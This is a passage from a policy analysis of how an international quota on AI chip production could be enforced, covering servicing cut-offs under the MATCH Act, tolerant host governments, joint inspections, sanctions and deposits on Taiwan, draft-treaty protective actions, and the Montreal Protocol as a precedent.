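As introduced in Congress in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, would require the government to refuse licences to service tools at advanced Chinese fabs. Its definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

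Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies on the basis of the American technology in their machines. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if it reported what it had done to stop Chinese fabs stockpiling equipment in the meantime. It could lift the controls on an ally that adopted matching ones, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. A chip agreement could use similar terms to keep suppliers compliant.

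The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (BillTrack50). In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By December, negotiators had reportedly softened the servicing ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission before servicing restricted tools in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

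The bill had not become law by 8 December. Senator Ruben Gallego thought it was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to lobby against it.

### What a cut-off would cost the violator

The fab in earlier examples, which processes 240,000 AI wafers a year, would lose about 37 percent of its output, or 795,000 accelerators, over the first six months if it had no spares. At Epoch AI's prices, the foundry would lose about $750 million of wafer revenue and $875 million of packaging revenue. That is about $16,000 for each chip in an undeclared run of 100,000. At p = 0.2, this loss would be just enough to deter a foundry that earned $3,000 on each undeclared chip.

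The designer could lose nearly $32 billion of scarcity rent, or $318,000 per undeclared chip, well above the minimum penalty of $200,000. But the chip price would probably rise as supply fell, so the designer would earn more on the chips it could still sell. A six-month stock of spares would also prevent almost all of the loss during those six months.

A cut-off would impose losses much sooner than a fine imposed after four years. Governments could also increase the loss in steps, stopping upgrades first, then engineers' visits, then parts and materials. A cut-off is also useful against a state that wants chips for military or strategic reasons, because it eventually stops production even if the threat fails to deter the state. With six months of spares, though, this fab could make another 2.16 million accelerators before its output began to fall. Governments facing a determined state would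 therefore need to block materials or disable the machines as well.

Stopping the machines would also stop production of lawful chips. If the same machines served all of TSMC's customers, it would lose about nine wafers for phones, computers and other products for every AI wafer. The foundry would lose much more revenue, which would deter it more strongly, but governments would be more reluctant to act. They could reduce the harm by cutting off advanced packaging lines first, because these mostly serve AI chips.

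A cut-off is also only partly reversible. After a winter storm cut power to its Texas fab in February 2021, Samsung needed more than a month to restore normal production, and the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers. An orderly shutdown would do less damage, but a fab that kept running on worn parts could harm its machines. Withdrawing the toolmakers' engineers would also remove outsiders who might notice undeclared production, so inspectors should stay.

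### Keeping the suppliers together

Cutting off an input that has suppliers in several countries requires those countries' governments to cooperate. If Lam Research stopped servicing a fab's etching machines, the fab could gradually switch to Tokyo Electron. Non-American toolmakers have sold billions of dollars of equipment a year to Chinese buyers that American companies are barred from supplying, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government could cut off their servicing without waiting for other countries, but it could also block the sanction by refusing to act.

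Dutch ministers resist American pressure. The trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). ASML also has up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

American pressure on allies has failed before. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan dropped the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less likely to provoke such defiance, because it follows years of negotiation and threatens the allies' commercial interests more than their security.

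Supplier countries that had signed a chip agreement would have agreed in advance to cut off a proven violator, so no government would be imposing its own law on the others. The agreement could also compensate toolmakers from a common fund for lost sales, since otherwise the companies that enforced the quota would bear much of the cost.

### Whether repeated use destroys the dependence

Every cut-off gives fabs a reason to buy from other suppliers. If each one led a fab to replace a fifth of the foreign inputs it still relied on, the fourth cut-off would do only about half as much harm as the first.

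South Korea began replacing Japanese supplies after Japan imposed even a mild restriction. Its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, as Korean companies expanded their own production and bought elsewhere. Japan eased its controls in 2023, but many of the lost sales were hard to win back.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that export controls clearly accelerated China's existing push for self-reliance. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also from CSIS, reports that Chinese fabs are replacing American tools with Japanese and European ones, which weakens sanctions that the United States imposes alone. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales only makes Chinese rivals develop tools faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls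 US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), though ASML would benefit if governments believed him.

China's progress in replacing foreign chipmaking tools varies greatly by machine. An executive quoted in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* said that every foreign tool, material and component has a Chinese version, though it may be less reliable. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced chips require. In lithography, SMIC has been testing a Chinese DUV machine rated for 28-nanometre chips, but Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* puts China a decade or more behind ASML. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* attributes China's slow progress in chipmaking equipment mainly to the complexity of the machines. If that is right, a few more cut-offs would not quickly end China's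 dependence on EUV.

TSMC and Samsung have less reason than SMIC to look for substitutes, because they would lose customers if they used worse tools. Sanctions for breaking a quota could also leave fabs more dependent on their suppliers than export controls do. SMIC can't get access to EUV machines by behaving well, so it has a strong reason to develop alternatives. A fab would have less to gain from developing its own supplies if it knew that deliveries would resume once it had paid its penalty and readmitted inspectors.

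The agreement could also restrict new equipment more tightly than chips. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would by default approve sales of AI chips between member states, but not sales of the machines that make them, because a country could build up its chip industry and then withdraw. A similar rule could limit each fab to three months of spare parts, and inspectors could count the parts. This would strengthen the threat of a cut-off, but an earthquake or a shipping delay could then stop a fab that was complying with the quota.

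## Host governments that tolerate cheating

Foreign suppliers can cut off a fab without its host state's consent, but most other penalties need that state's police, courts and border officials. A government that gains from overproduction may help slowly or not at all, which lowers both p and F for the firm.

### What the host state gains

The tax gain depends on which company keeps the profit. At a tax rate of 20 percent, TSMC's ordinary margin of about $1,350 on a B200 would bring Taiwan $270 per undeclared chip, or $27 million for a run of 100,000. If a company in the host state kept the whole $40,000 rent, the tax on the same run would be $800 million. The designer's government, which for Nvidia is the United States, may therefore have a stronger fiscal reason to tolerate cheating than the host state has.

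Jobs, exports and share prices probably matter more to Taiwan than the tax. Its chip industry has made its stock market the world's fifth largest, and its leaders have been uneasy about restricting that industry, according to the Taipei Times. In 2025, Taiwan curbed chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its de facto embassy there, then reversed the decision two days later. The government also owns 6 percent of TSMC, so a $20 billion fine paid to an international authority would cost it about $1.2 billion.

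A host state with its own AI programme gains the chips as well. This applies most to China, because export controls prevent its companies from legally buying the best foreign accelerators.

### From understaffing to state orders

Host governments can fail to enforce a quota in ways that range from hiring too few inspectors to ordering the covert run themselves. The table splits p into the chances that the authorities notice, prove and punish a run. The figures are illustrative and leave out penalties from other countries.

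| Host government's conduct | Notice | Prove | Punish | p | F per chip | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 50% | 60% | 67% | 0.2 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Too few inspectors | 25% | 60% | 67% | 0.1 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Wilful neglect | 25% | 30% | 33% | 0.025 | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| State-ordered production | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0 | None | None |

If the only problem is a shortage of inspectors, doubling F to $400,000 restores deterrence. If the government wilfully neglects enforcement, F would have to reach $1.6 million, and that same government would have to collect it.

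An understaffed inspectorate and a deliberately neglectful one look similar from abroad, since neither finds many violations. A ministry can also neglect enforcement without a written order, by warning a fab before each visit or delaying a case until the limitation period ends. Other countries could test a government's intentions by offering it money and trained staff, which a government that merely lacks inspectors has good reason to accept.

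### Gaps in host law

Even a willing government may lack the laws it needs. In June 2026, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not in themselves a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn sellers about the American rules, but prosecutors had to rely on charges such as falsifying documents. The Taipei Times reported that such charges can be harder to bring. The press release on the first detentions did not mention Japan, the alleged transit country, or the authorities' suspicion that an earlier batch had already got through.

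A similar gap would weaken a fab quota. Inspectors who found hidden dies would have evidence that the fab had broken the agreement, but local prosecutors generally can't search a company or seize its sales records unless they suspect a crime under their own law. If prosecutors had to prove forgery before they could act, and could do so for only half of otherwise punishable runs, p would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The maximum sentence for forgery would also be the same whether the document hid 1,000 chips or 100,000.

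Filling a gap in criminal law can take many months, as Taiwan's planned export offence shows. A chip agreement could avoid the delay by withholding a country's first quota until its legislature had made undeclared production a crime. However, withholding Taiwan's quota would stop most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips.

### National inspectorates that report upward

The cheapest way to inspect fabs is to let national agencies do it and report the results to the international authority. These agencies know the local law and language, and they don't need a foreign government's permission to enter a plant. The European Union used national agencies to approve new cars, and the Volkswagen scandal showed how badly this could fail.

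Carmakers could choose which country's authority approved a model, and the approval was valid throughout the EU, so a strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one. EU law had banned software that cheats emissions tests since 2007. By 2011, European Commission researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted several times the legal limit. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that national authorities had nevertheless failed to look for such software. American researchers and regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating, although about 8.5 million of the 11 million affected cars were in Europe.

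Volkswagen also paid much less at home. In 2017 it agreed to $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 per car. The following year, German prosecutors fined it €1 billion over 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 per car. German law capped the punitive part of the fine at €5 million, and the rest only took back profit, so the gap isn't proof of favouritism. But even without favouritism, a host state's law can make F far smaller than it would be under a foreign government.

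Fabs can't change countries as easily as carmakers could choose which authority approved their cars. But governments compete for new fabs, and promising lenient inspections would cost them less than a subsidy.

### How the IAEA and Euratom divide the work

Nuclear safeguards give national agencies a smaller role, because IAEA inspectors check each state's accounts for themselves. A state can still obstruct inspections by rejecting particular inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

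A suspected state can't block the IAEA's verdict. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare a violation by majority vote, as it did against Iran in 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Only the UN Security Council can then impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, goes further in bypassing national governments. Plant operators report directly to the European Commission, whose inspectors have a right of access to all relevant places, records and people. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for a warrant. It can also punish a company by withdrawing its nuclear material or placing the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990, the Commission imposed outside administration on a fuel plant in Lingen,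 Germany, that had accidentally shipped nuclear material to the United States.

In EU countries without nuclear weapons, the IAEA and Euratom inspect jointly. Since 1992 they have shared tasks and equipment to avoid duplicating work, but the IAEA must still reach its own conclusions.

Joint inspection would suit fabs too. National staff could do the daily counts of wafers and scrap, while international inspectors retested samples and kept their own right of entry. If a neglectful national agency noticed only 10 percent of undeclared runs and international inspectors independently noticed 40 percent, together they would notice 46 percent, nearly as many as in the base example. But proof and punishment would still depend on the host state unless the authority had powers like Euratom's. Euratom's members accept a common court, and the United States and China don't share one.

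### When a council member is the suspect

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected country and the country requesting the visit must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

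The draft does not require a suspected member to abstain from voting. If the United States suspected an undeclared run at SMIC, China could block the inspection or reject the inspectors, and then prevent the council from finding a violation. The United States could likewise protect Intel, or a fab in Taiwan or South Korea that secretly supplied American buyers.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run their own verification, using everything the technical body learns. It also allows any party to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Outside emergencies, milder measures such as trade restrictions should come first. But these actions are meant to stop activities aimed at developing superintelligence, and it is unclear whether a fab that overproduces chips for profit would qualify. A country that can't get an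 inspection approved would therefore have few options between protest and a serious confrontation.

The draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention requires a vote to block an inspection rather than to approve one. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the rule is untested. In a council of two, excluding only the suspect would let the accuser decide alone, so the chip council would need either more members, which the draft allows, or an independent panel to settle such cases.

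A veto favours whichever side benefits if the council does nothing. For example, the draft's ban on making AI chips at unmonitored plants ends only when the technical body declares the monitoring acceptable. The United States could veto that declaration and so keep a suspected Chinese fab closed. A quota that lapsed each year unless both countries renewed it would give accusers similar power, and either country could abuse that power to shut down a rival's honest chipmaker.

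### Making the state liable

The agreement could make the host state pay any part of the fine that its firm doesn't, or deduct the overrun from a national quota. The total penalty would then depend less on the firm's wealth or the leniency of the host state's courts.

Suppose tolerating a covert production run brings the host state $8,000 in tax per chip, and other countries have a 10 percent chance of proving that it tolerated the run. A liability above $80,000 per chip would make tolerance unprofitable. If the state also wanted the chips for its own AI programme and valued each one at $50,000 more than it cost, the liability would have to exceed $580,000 per chip. Other countries might need trade sanctions to collect it.

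The EU has made a government pay for failing to police private firms. In 1991, the Court of Justice ruled that France had not enforced limits on catching and selling undersized fish in the 1980s. Commission inspectors kept finding such fish in French ports, and in 2005 the Court ordered France to pay €20 million, plus about €58 million for every further six months that it failed to comply. France paid the €20 million and one of the half-yearly penalties, and the Commission then accepted that French controls had improved. Liability seems to have worked, but only about 14 years after the first ruling.

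Holding states liable for their firms' overproduction also gives a government a reason to hide a covert production run that its own inspectors discover. The agreement should therefore reduce or waive liability for states that promptly report and prosecute their own firms.

### Checking the inspectors

Inspectors who stay at one fab for years may befriend its managers or hope for a job there. Rotating foreign inspectors every two years would limit this, but they would know the plant less well. If each needed six months to learn it, a quarter of every posting would go on training. Staggering the postings would keep some experienced people on site. The host should be able to reject only a few names a year from a long list, so that it couldn't remove every inspector who asked awkward questions.

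An outside body could also audit the national inspectorates. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU gave the Commission power to test cars itself and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle. A quota authority could go further and plant errors to test inspectors, for example by asking a supplier to report more blank wafers than it had delivered. If an agency caught 6 of 20 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would be 12 to 54 percent, too wide to distinguish a poor agency from an average one. If it caught 30 of 100, the interval would be 21 to 40 percent.

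National intelligence helps most when the host government itself is cheating. Taiwan was under IAEA safeguards when it pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, which then pressed Taiwan to shut down a key reactor. But intelligence agencies may hide their evidence to protect their sources, and they can be badly wrong, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A quota authority should use their tips to choose where to inspect and base penalties on what inspectors find. Independent scientists can also raise the alarm, as they did over illegal production of the gas CFC-11 in China.

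### Sovereignty and trade secrets

Governments may object to giving foreigners a right to enter their most valuable factories, and Taiwan would have a particular reason to. Scher and colleagues suggest it could join through an arrangement like the one under which it already accepts IAEA inspections, with the United States as the third party. Taiwan would then answer to a council that includes China but not Taiwan. Taiwan could insist on excluding Chinese inspectors from its fabs, but China would then have less reason to trust the results.

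Supporters of inspection can reply that rivals have accepted similar intrusions to gain assurance about each other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of designated missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles without entering the plants. Chips are so small that gate monitoring would work less well at a fab, and inspectors would have to go inside. The silicon in 200,000 large dies weighs about 290 kg and would fit in a van, and someone could carry enough dies for 1,000 B200s in a briefcase.

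The draft treaty requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but forbids it to withhold any information relevant to compliance from the United States and China. TSMC's yields could therefore reach the Chinese government, which backs SMIC. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and consider it the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

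One proposal for verifying compliance with rules on AI computation is a data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse sensitive data without revealing it. A similar facility could compare a fab's yields with its suppliers' records and report to the council only whether they matched. Inspectors would still have to retest dies inside the fab, because the facility couldn't detect a false yield figure that agreed with all the other records.

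## Sanctions on Taiwan and other dominant producers

If a host state neither polices its fabs nor pays for their overproduction, other governments can try to punish it with trade sanctions. Sanctioning Taiwan is hard because the governments that would do it need its chips. Taiwan also needs their markets, their chipmaking tools and American protection from China, so each side has leverage over the other.

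The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that trade can be made more reliable by hostages, things a party would lose by breaking the deal. A supplier that has to buy special equipment for one customer will charge less if the customer would lose something by cancelling the order. But mutual dependence also protects a quota violator, because its customers will put up with a lot before they give up its chips.

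### The threat as a short game

Suppose Taiwan first decides whether to tolerate an undeclared run. If inspectors later prove that it did, the enforcing governments must choose between punishing Taiwan and letting the violation pass. Let C be the harm they would suffer from punishing Taiwan, and L the harm they would suffer from letting the violation pass, including harm from the extra chips and from the further cheating that leniency would encourage. They will punish Taiwan only if C is less than L. Taiwan can work this out beforehand, so it can ignore a threat that doesn't meet this condition, however painful the punishment would be.

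To deter Taiwan, a credible sanction must also be large enough that Taiwan's loss, multiplied by the chance that inspectors prove its role, exceeds its gain from the covert run.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) analyses threats that the threatener would not want to carry out once they had failed. Such a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as when a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one. But the target has to believe it. The threatener can make the threat more believable by changing its own incentives in advance, for example by staking its reputation or by giving the decision to an agent who wouldn't suffer the harm.

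### What each side would lose

Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends on what counts as advanced. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) gives it 68 percent of world capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below, and 80 percent of capacity that uses extreme ultraviolet light. For the most complex logic chips, ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, puts the share at 92 percent. ITIF also cites a US International Trade Commission working paper estimating that a major disruption would raise American logic chip prices by 59 percent.

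In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in a confidential study that US output would fall by 11 percent without Taiwanese chips, according to Taiwan News. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $3.3 trillion. The association had an interest in stressing the danger, because it was seeking subsidies for American fabs. A war over Taiwan would reduce US output by 6.6 percent in the first year, or about $2 trillion, according to an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026), although a war would also disrupt shipping and financial markets.

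Semiconductors contribute around one-fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to DW, or roughly $180 billion a year. Taiwan exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025, equal to around 70 percent of its GDP, and almost a third of those exports went to the United States.

The table applies the game to the base run of 100,000 accelerators and assumes that letting the run pass would cost the enforcers $10 billion. With the $800 million tax gain and the 10 percent chance of proof used earlier, a sanction must cost Taiwan more than $8 billion and the enforcers less than $10 billion.

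| Sanction | Cost to enforcers | Cost to Taiwan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year ban on all Taiwanese chips | $3.3 trillion for the United States alone | About $180 billion | Large enough, but not credible |
| 25 percent US tariff on all chip imports | About $58 billion in the first year | Depends on who absorbs the tariff | Not credible |
| Loss of voting rights | Almost nothing | Little | Credible, but too small |
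| Loss of a $10 billion deposit | Nothing | $10 billion | Credible and large enough |

The tariff figure comes from ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), which estimates a first-year loss of $170 per American. A total ban would be worth imposing only if the United States valued the harm from each undeclared accelerator at more than $33 million.

A total ban would hurt Taiwan so much that even a small chance of one might deter it. On the table's assumptions, Taiwan would stop tolerating the run if it thought a proven violation had more than a 4.4 percent chance of leading to a ban. But governments that really committed to a 5 percent chance would face an expected cost of $165 billion for each proven violation, to prevent a loss of $10 billion, so Taiwan could reasonably conclude they were bluffing.

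### Threats small enough to carry out

A large threat may not be believed, so Schelling suggests dividing it into a series of small ones. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid may not seem serious, but it can cut aid a little after each small misuse of funds. Carrying out the first few threats makes the rest more believable. Under a quota agreement, a state could lose $1 billion of its deposit for every 10,000 undeclared chips that inspectors prove it tolerated. This would work better than a ban that applied only above 500,000 chips, which a state could avoid by staying just below the threshold.

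Schelling also recommends leaving as little as possible to judgment, since both sides will look for a way out when the time comes. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would adjust each country's aid to reward good policies and punish bad ones. Nobody took this very seriously, because the agency hadn't fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had adjusted them. Similarly, a chip agreement needs to set each state's quota and schedule of penalties before anyone breaks the rules.

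Taiwan's fishing industry has faced both sanctions and the threat of them. In November 2005, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna cut Taiwan's 2006 bigeye limit from 16,500 tonnes to 4,600, after Japan accused Taiwanese boats of overfishing and disguising their catches. Taiwan scrapped more than 100 large boats and later won back much of its quota. In 2015, the European Union warned that it might ban Taiwanese fish. Taiwan passed stricter laws, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019 without imposing a ban. Both measures were credible partly because the buyers could easily get fish elsewhere. Because chip buyers can't easily switch suppliers, sanctions on Taiwan's chip industry would have to exempt the chips themselves.

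### Evidence on when sanctions work

Sanctions often fail once governments impose them. The New York Times (2022) reports that sanctions in one large database completely achieved about 35 percent of their objectives. Threats seem to work better, according to *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025). One reason is that governments willing to give in tend to do so before sanctions start, so the ones that end up sanctioned are the stubborn ones. Success rates for imposed sanctions therefore understate how well a credible threat deters.

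According to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, states that threatened sanctions never imposed them in almost half of cases. Some of those targets had given in, while in other cases the threatening state backed down. *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions* summarises Timothy Peterson's study of American threats from 1971 to 2000. Peterson found that when the United States had recently backed down against one country, the next target was significantly less likely to comply. He found weaker evidence that recently imposing sanctions made the next target more likely to comply. If the same holds for chips, threatening to ban Taiwanese chips could do more harm than making no threat, because backing down would also weaken threats against other producers.

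Severe sanctions succeed more often, which seems to favour large threats. In *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages*, Heinrich, Kobayashi and Morgan tested many statistical models because earlier studies had disagreed. They found that severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions predicted success for both threatened and imposed sanctions. Deposits can combine these two factors, since they can cost the violator a great deal without hurting the enforcers, and an international body can hold them.

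*Using the Carrot as the Stick* finds that states that receive more American aid give in more often to American threats. By analogy, Taiwan's reliance on American weapons and political support should make it more responsive than most targets. However, the United States could hardly threaten to withdraw its protection over a quota violation, because this would increase the risk of a war far more damaging than the violation.

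### South Korea, the United States and China

Other chip producers depend on the enforcers in different ways. The capacity figures in the table cover old and new processes and come from Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*.

| Producer | Share of foundry capacity, 2023 | What others need from it | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 46% | Most of the world's advanced logic chips | Tools, chip designs, American protection |
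| South Korea | 12% | Most high-bandwidth memory | Tools, materials, American protection |
| United States | 6% | Chip designs, design software, tools | Taiwanese chips, Korean memory, Chinese rare earths |
| China | 26% | Older chips, rare earths | Advanced chips, memory and lithography machines |

South Korea has nearly as much control over the supply of AI chips as Taiwan, because SK hynix and Samsung earned 83 percent of the revenue from memory for AI chips in the second quarter of 2026. But enforcers could punish one company at a time. Samsung has only about 6 percent of the foundry market, so a ban on chips from its foundry would harm buyers far less than a ban on TSMC's.

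The United States and China are both producers, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each could veto a finding against itself. Either could still impose its own sanctions on the other, but it would risk retaliation. In October 2025, China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports. Within weeks, it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. A quota dispute would probably end in a similar bargain, whatever penalty the agreement prescribed, because each country has shown that it can hurt the other.

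### New fabs abroad

In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion, which would pay for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). These plants will reduce American dependence on Taiwan only slowly. Van Gerven cites forecasts that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall from 68 to 60 percent by 2027, while the American share rises from 12 to 17 percent. If the cost of losing Taiwan's chips fell in proportion to Taiwan's share, it would drop from $3.3 trillion to about $2.9 trillion, so the threat of a total ban would still not be credible.

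Haver Analytics argues that overseas plants reinforce Taiwan's position, because TSMC keeps its most advanced research and process knowledge on the island. A plant in Arizona might keep running for a while if Taiwan cut it off, but it would fall behind.

The new plants also give the United States something to seize. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, uses a simple game to show that a hostage makes a promise believable if losing the hostage would hurt its owner more than cheating would benefit them. In that game, the owner always loses the hostage after cheating. If the chance of losing it is only 20 percent, the hostage for the base run must be worth $20 billion, the same as the fine calculated earlier. That is less than a tenth of TSMC's planned American investment.

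Yet American customers and workers would also suffer if the government closed TSMC's American plants. The government could instead take the plants over and keep them open, but TSMC might then fear that it would invent a violation to get them. Williamson recognized this danger and suggested that a king with two daughters he loves equally should offer the uglier one as a hostage, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. For a chip agreement, a deposit at a neutral bank would be safer than a fab in an enforcing country. The plants also make the United States a host state with its own jobs to protect.

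### The ladder of state penalties

The mildest penalty is to suspend a state's voting rights. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did this to Syria in 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Suspension puts very little burden on the enforcers, but it would matter little to a state that expects to gain billions. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Taiwan would have no Executive Council vote to suspend.

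In January 2026, the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and signalled that broader tariffs might follow, according to ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*. The tariff shows that a government will tax some of the chips it needs, although its purpose was not to enforce a quota.

A binding quota could make tariffs cheaper for the enforcers. Sellers normally respond to a tariff by supplying less, which raises the price. If the quota fixed the number of chips and all the main buying countries charged the same tariff, buyers would still pay about $50,000. With a 25 percent tariff, the seller would receive $40,000 of that, and the scarcity rent would fall from $40,000 to $30,000. But Nvidia, as the designer, collects most of that rent, so the tariff would mainly punish Nvidia unless TSMC had raised its prices. If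 only one country imposed the tariff, sellers would send their chips elsewhere.

The state could make a deposit in addition to those from firms. Taiwan's central bank holds around $600 billion in foreign reserves, so a deposit of $10 billion would be less than 2 percent of them. If Taiwan also wanted the chips for its own AI programme, the deposit would have to be $58 billion, almost a tenth of its reserves, based on 100,000 chips at the $580,000 per chip calculated earlier. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, then argued for years about whether they could lawfully keep the money. A state that had agreed to the terms in advance would have less ground to object to losing its deposit.

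After deposits, the enforcers could withhold chips and tools. Refusing chips to Taiwan would have little effect, because Taiwan makes them. Refusing new lithography machines would hurt more, since TSMC would struggle to expand or move to its next process. Toolmakers would lose sales, but unlike a refusal to service existing machines, this sanction could be credible because TSMC could still supply its customers with the machines it has.

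In the draft treaty, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a party give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Because the Council can only call for sanctions, each government would still decide whether to impose them and bear the cost. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives governments less discretion. If a country wins a case and the loser doesn't comply, members authorise retaliation unless all of them, including the winner, agree to block it. A chip agreement could apply its smaller penalties the same way.

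### Protective actions

The most severe measures allowed by Article XII of the draft are sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. That party must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The article forbids using such an action to annex territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions, and the Executive Council reviews each one.

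Scher and colleagues argue that stating these powers openly strengthens deterrence and makes them harder to abuse. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. Force could also stop a government that no financial penalty would deter, including one that expects superintelligence to protect it from punishment. If a secret project really threatened everyone's survival, the loss from allowing it, L, could exceed even the harm from destroying a fab.

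That reasoning doesn't extend to ordinary overproduction. A strike on a major TSMC plant could do much of the harm of a total ban, and for far longer, because the owners would have to rebuild the plant. It could also kill workers who knew nothing of the undeclared production. Article XII depends on what the suspect intends to build, whereas Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts. Inspectors may be able to count undeclared chips, but the count wouldn't show whether the chips were meant to run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. If the evidence pointed to a dangerous project, seizing the chips at the data centre would stop it with less damage than attacking the fab.

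Escalation is the greater danger. China hasn't ruled out taking Taiwan by force. Article XII would let China present a strike on a Taiwanese fab as enforcement, and the United States would already have promised not to treat a measured strike as aggression. The ban on annexation would offer little protection, because China already claims Taiwan as its territory. If the Council reviewed the strike, China could veto a finding against itself. The United States might respond militarily despite its promise, and the dispute over a chip quota could become a war between nuclear powers.

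Taiwan probably couldn't sign the treaty in the ordinary way, because most countries don't recognise it as a state and it isn't a member of the United Nations. But it joined the WTO in 2002 as a separate customs territory, and it accepts quotas from the Atlantic tuna commission without being a full member. The US and Taiwan made their January 2026 trade deal through the two unofficial offices that serve in place of embassies. A similar arrangement could bind Taiwan to a chip quota, but it might not give Taiwan the protections that the draft treaty offers to "Parties".

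Taiwan would have good reason to refuse an agreement that exposed its fabs to attack without giving it a vote. The agreement could instead set separate penalties for breaking the chip quota, with denial of new tools as the most severe, and state that overproduction alone never justifies force. This would give up a threat that the enforcers could rarely risk carrying out. Governments could still respond to a superintelligence project under Article XII, but they would need evidence of the project itself, not just of missing chips.

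## Enforcement of the CFC production limits

None of these penalties has yet been used to enforce a limit on chips. The nearest precedent for a worldwide production limit is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries enforcing it have faced both smuggling and secret production. The best-known of these chemicals are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

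### Limits, reports and trade rules

The Protocol limits each country's production and its consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each tonne by the damage the chemical does to ozone compared with CFC-11. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level in 1989. They had to stop making and importing new CFCs by 1996, with small exemptions. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999 and stop by 2010.

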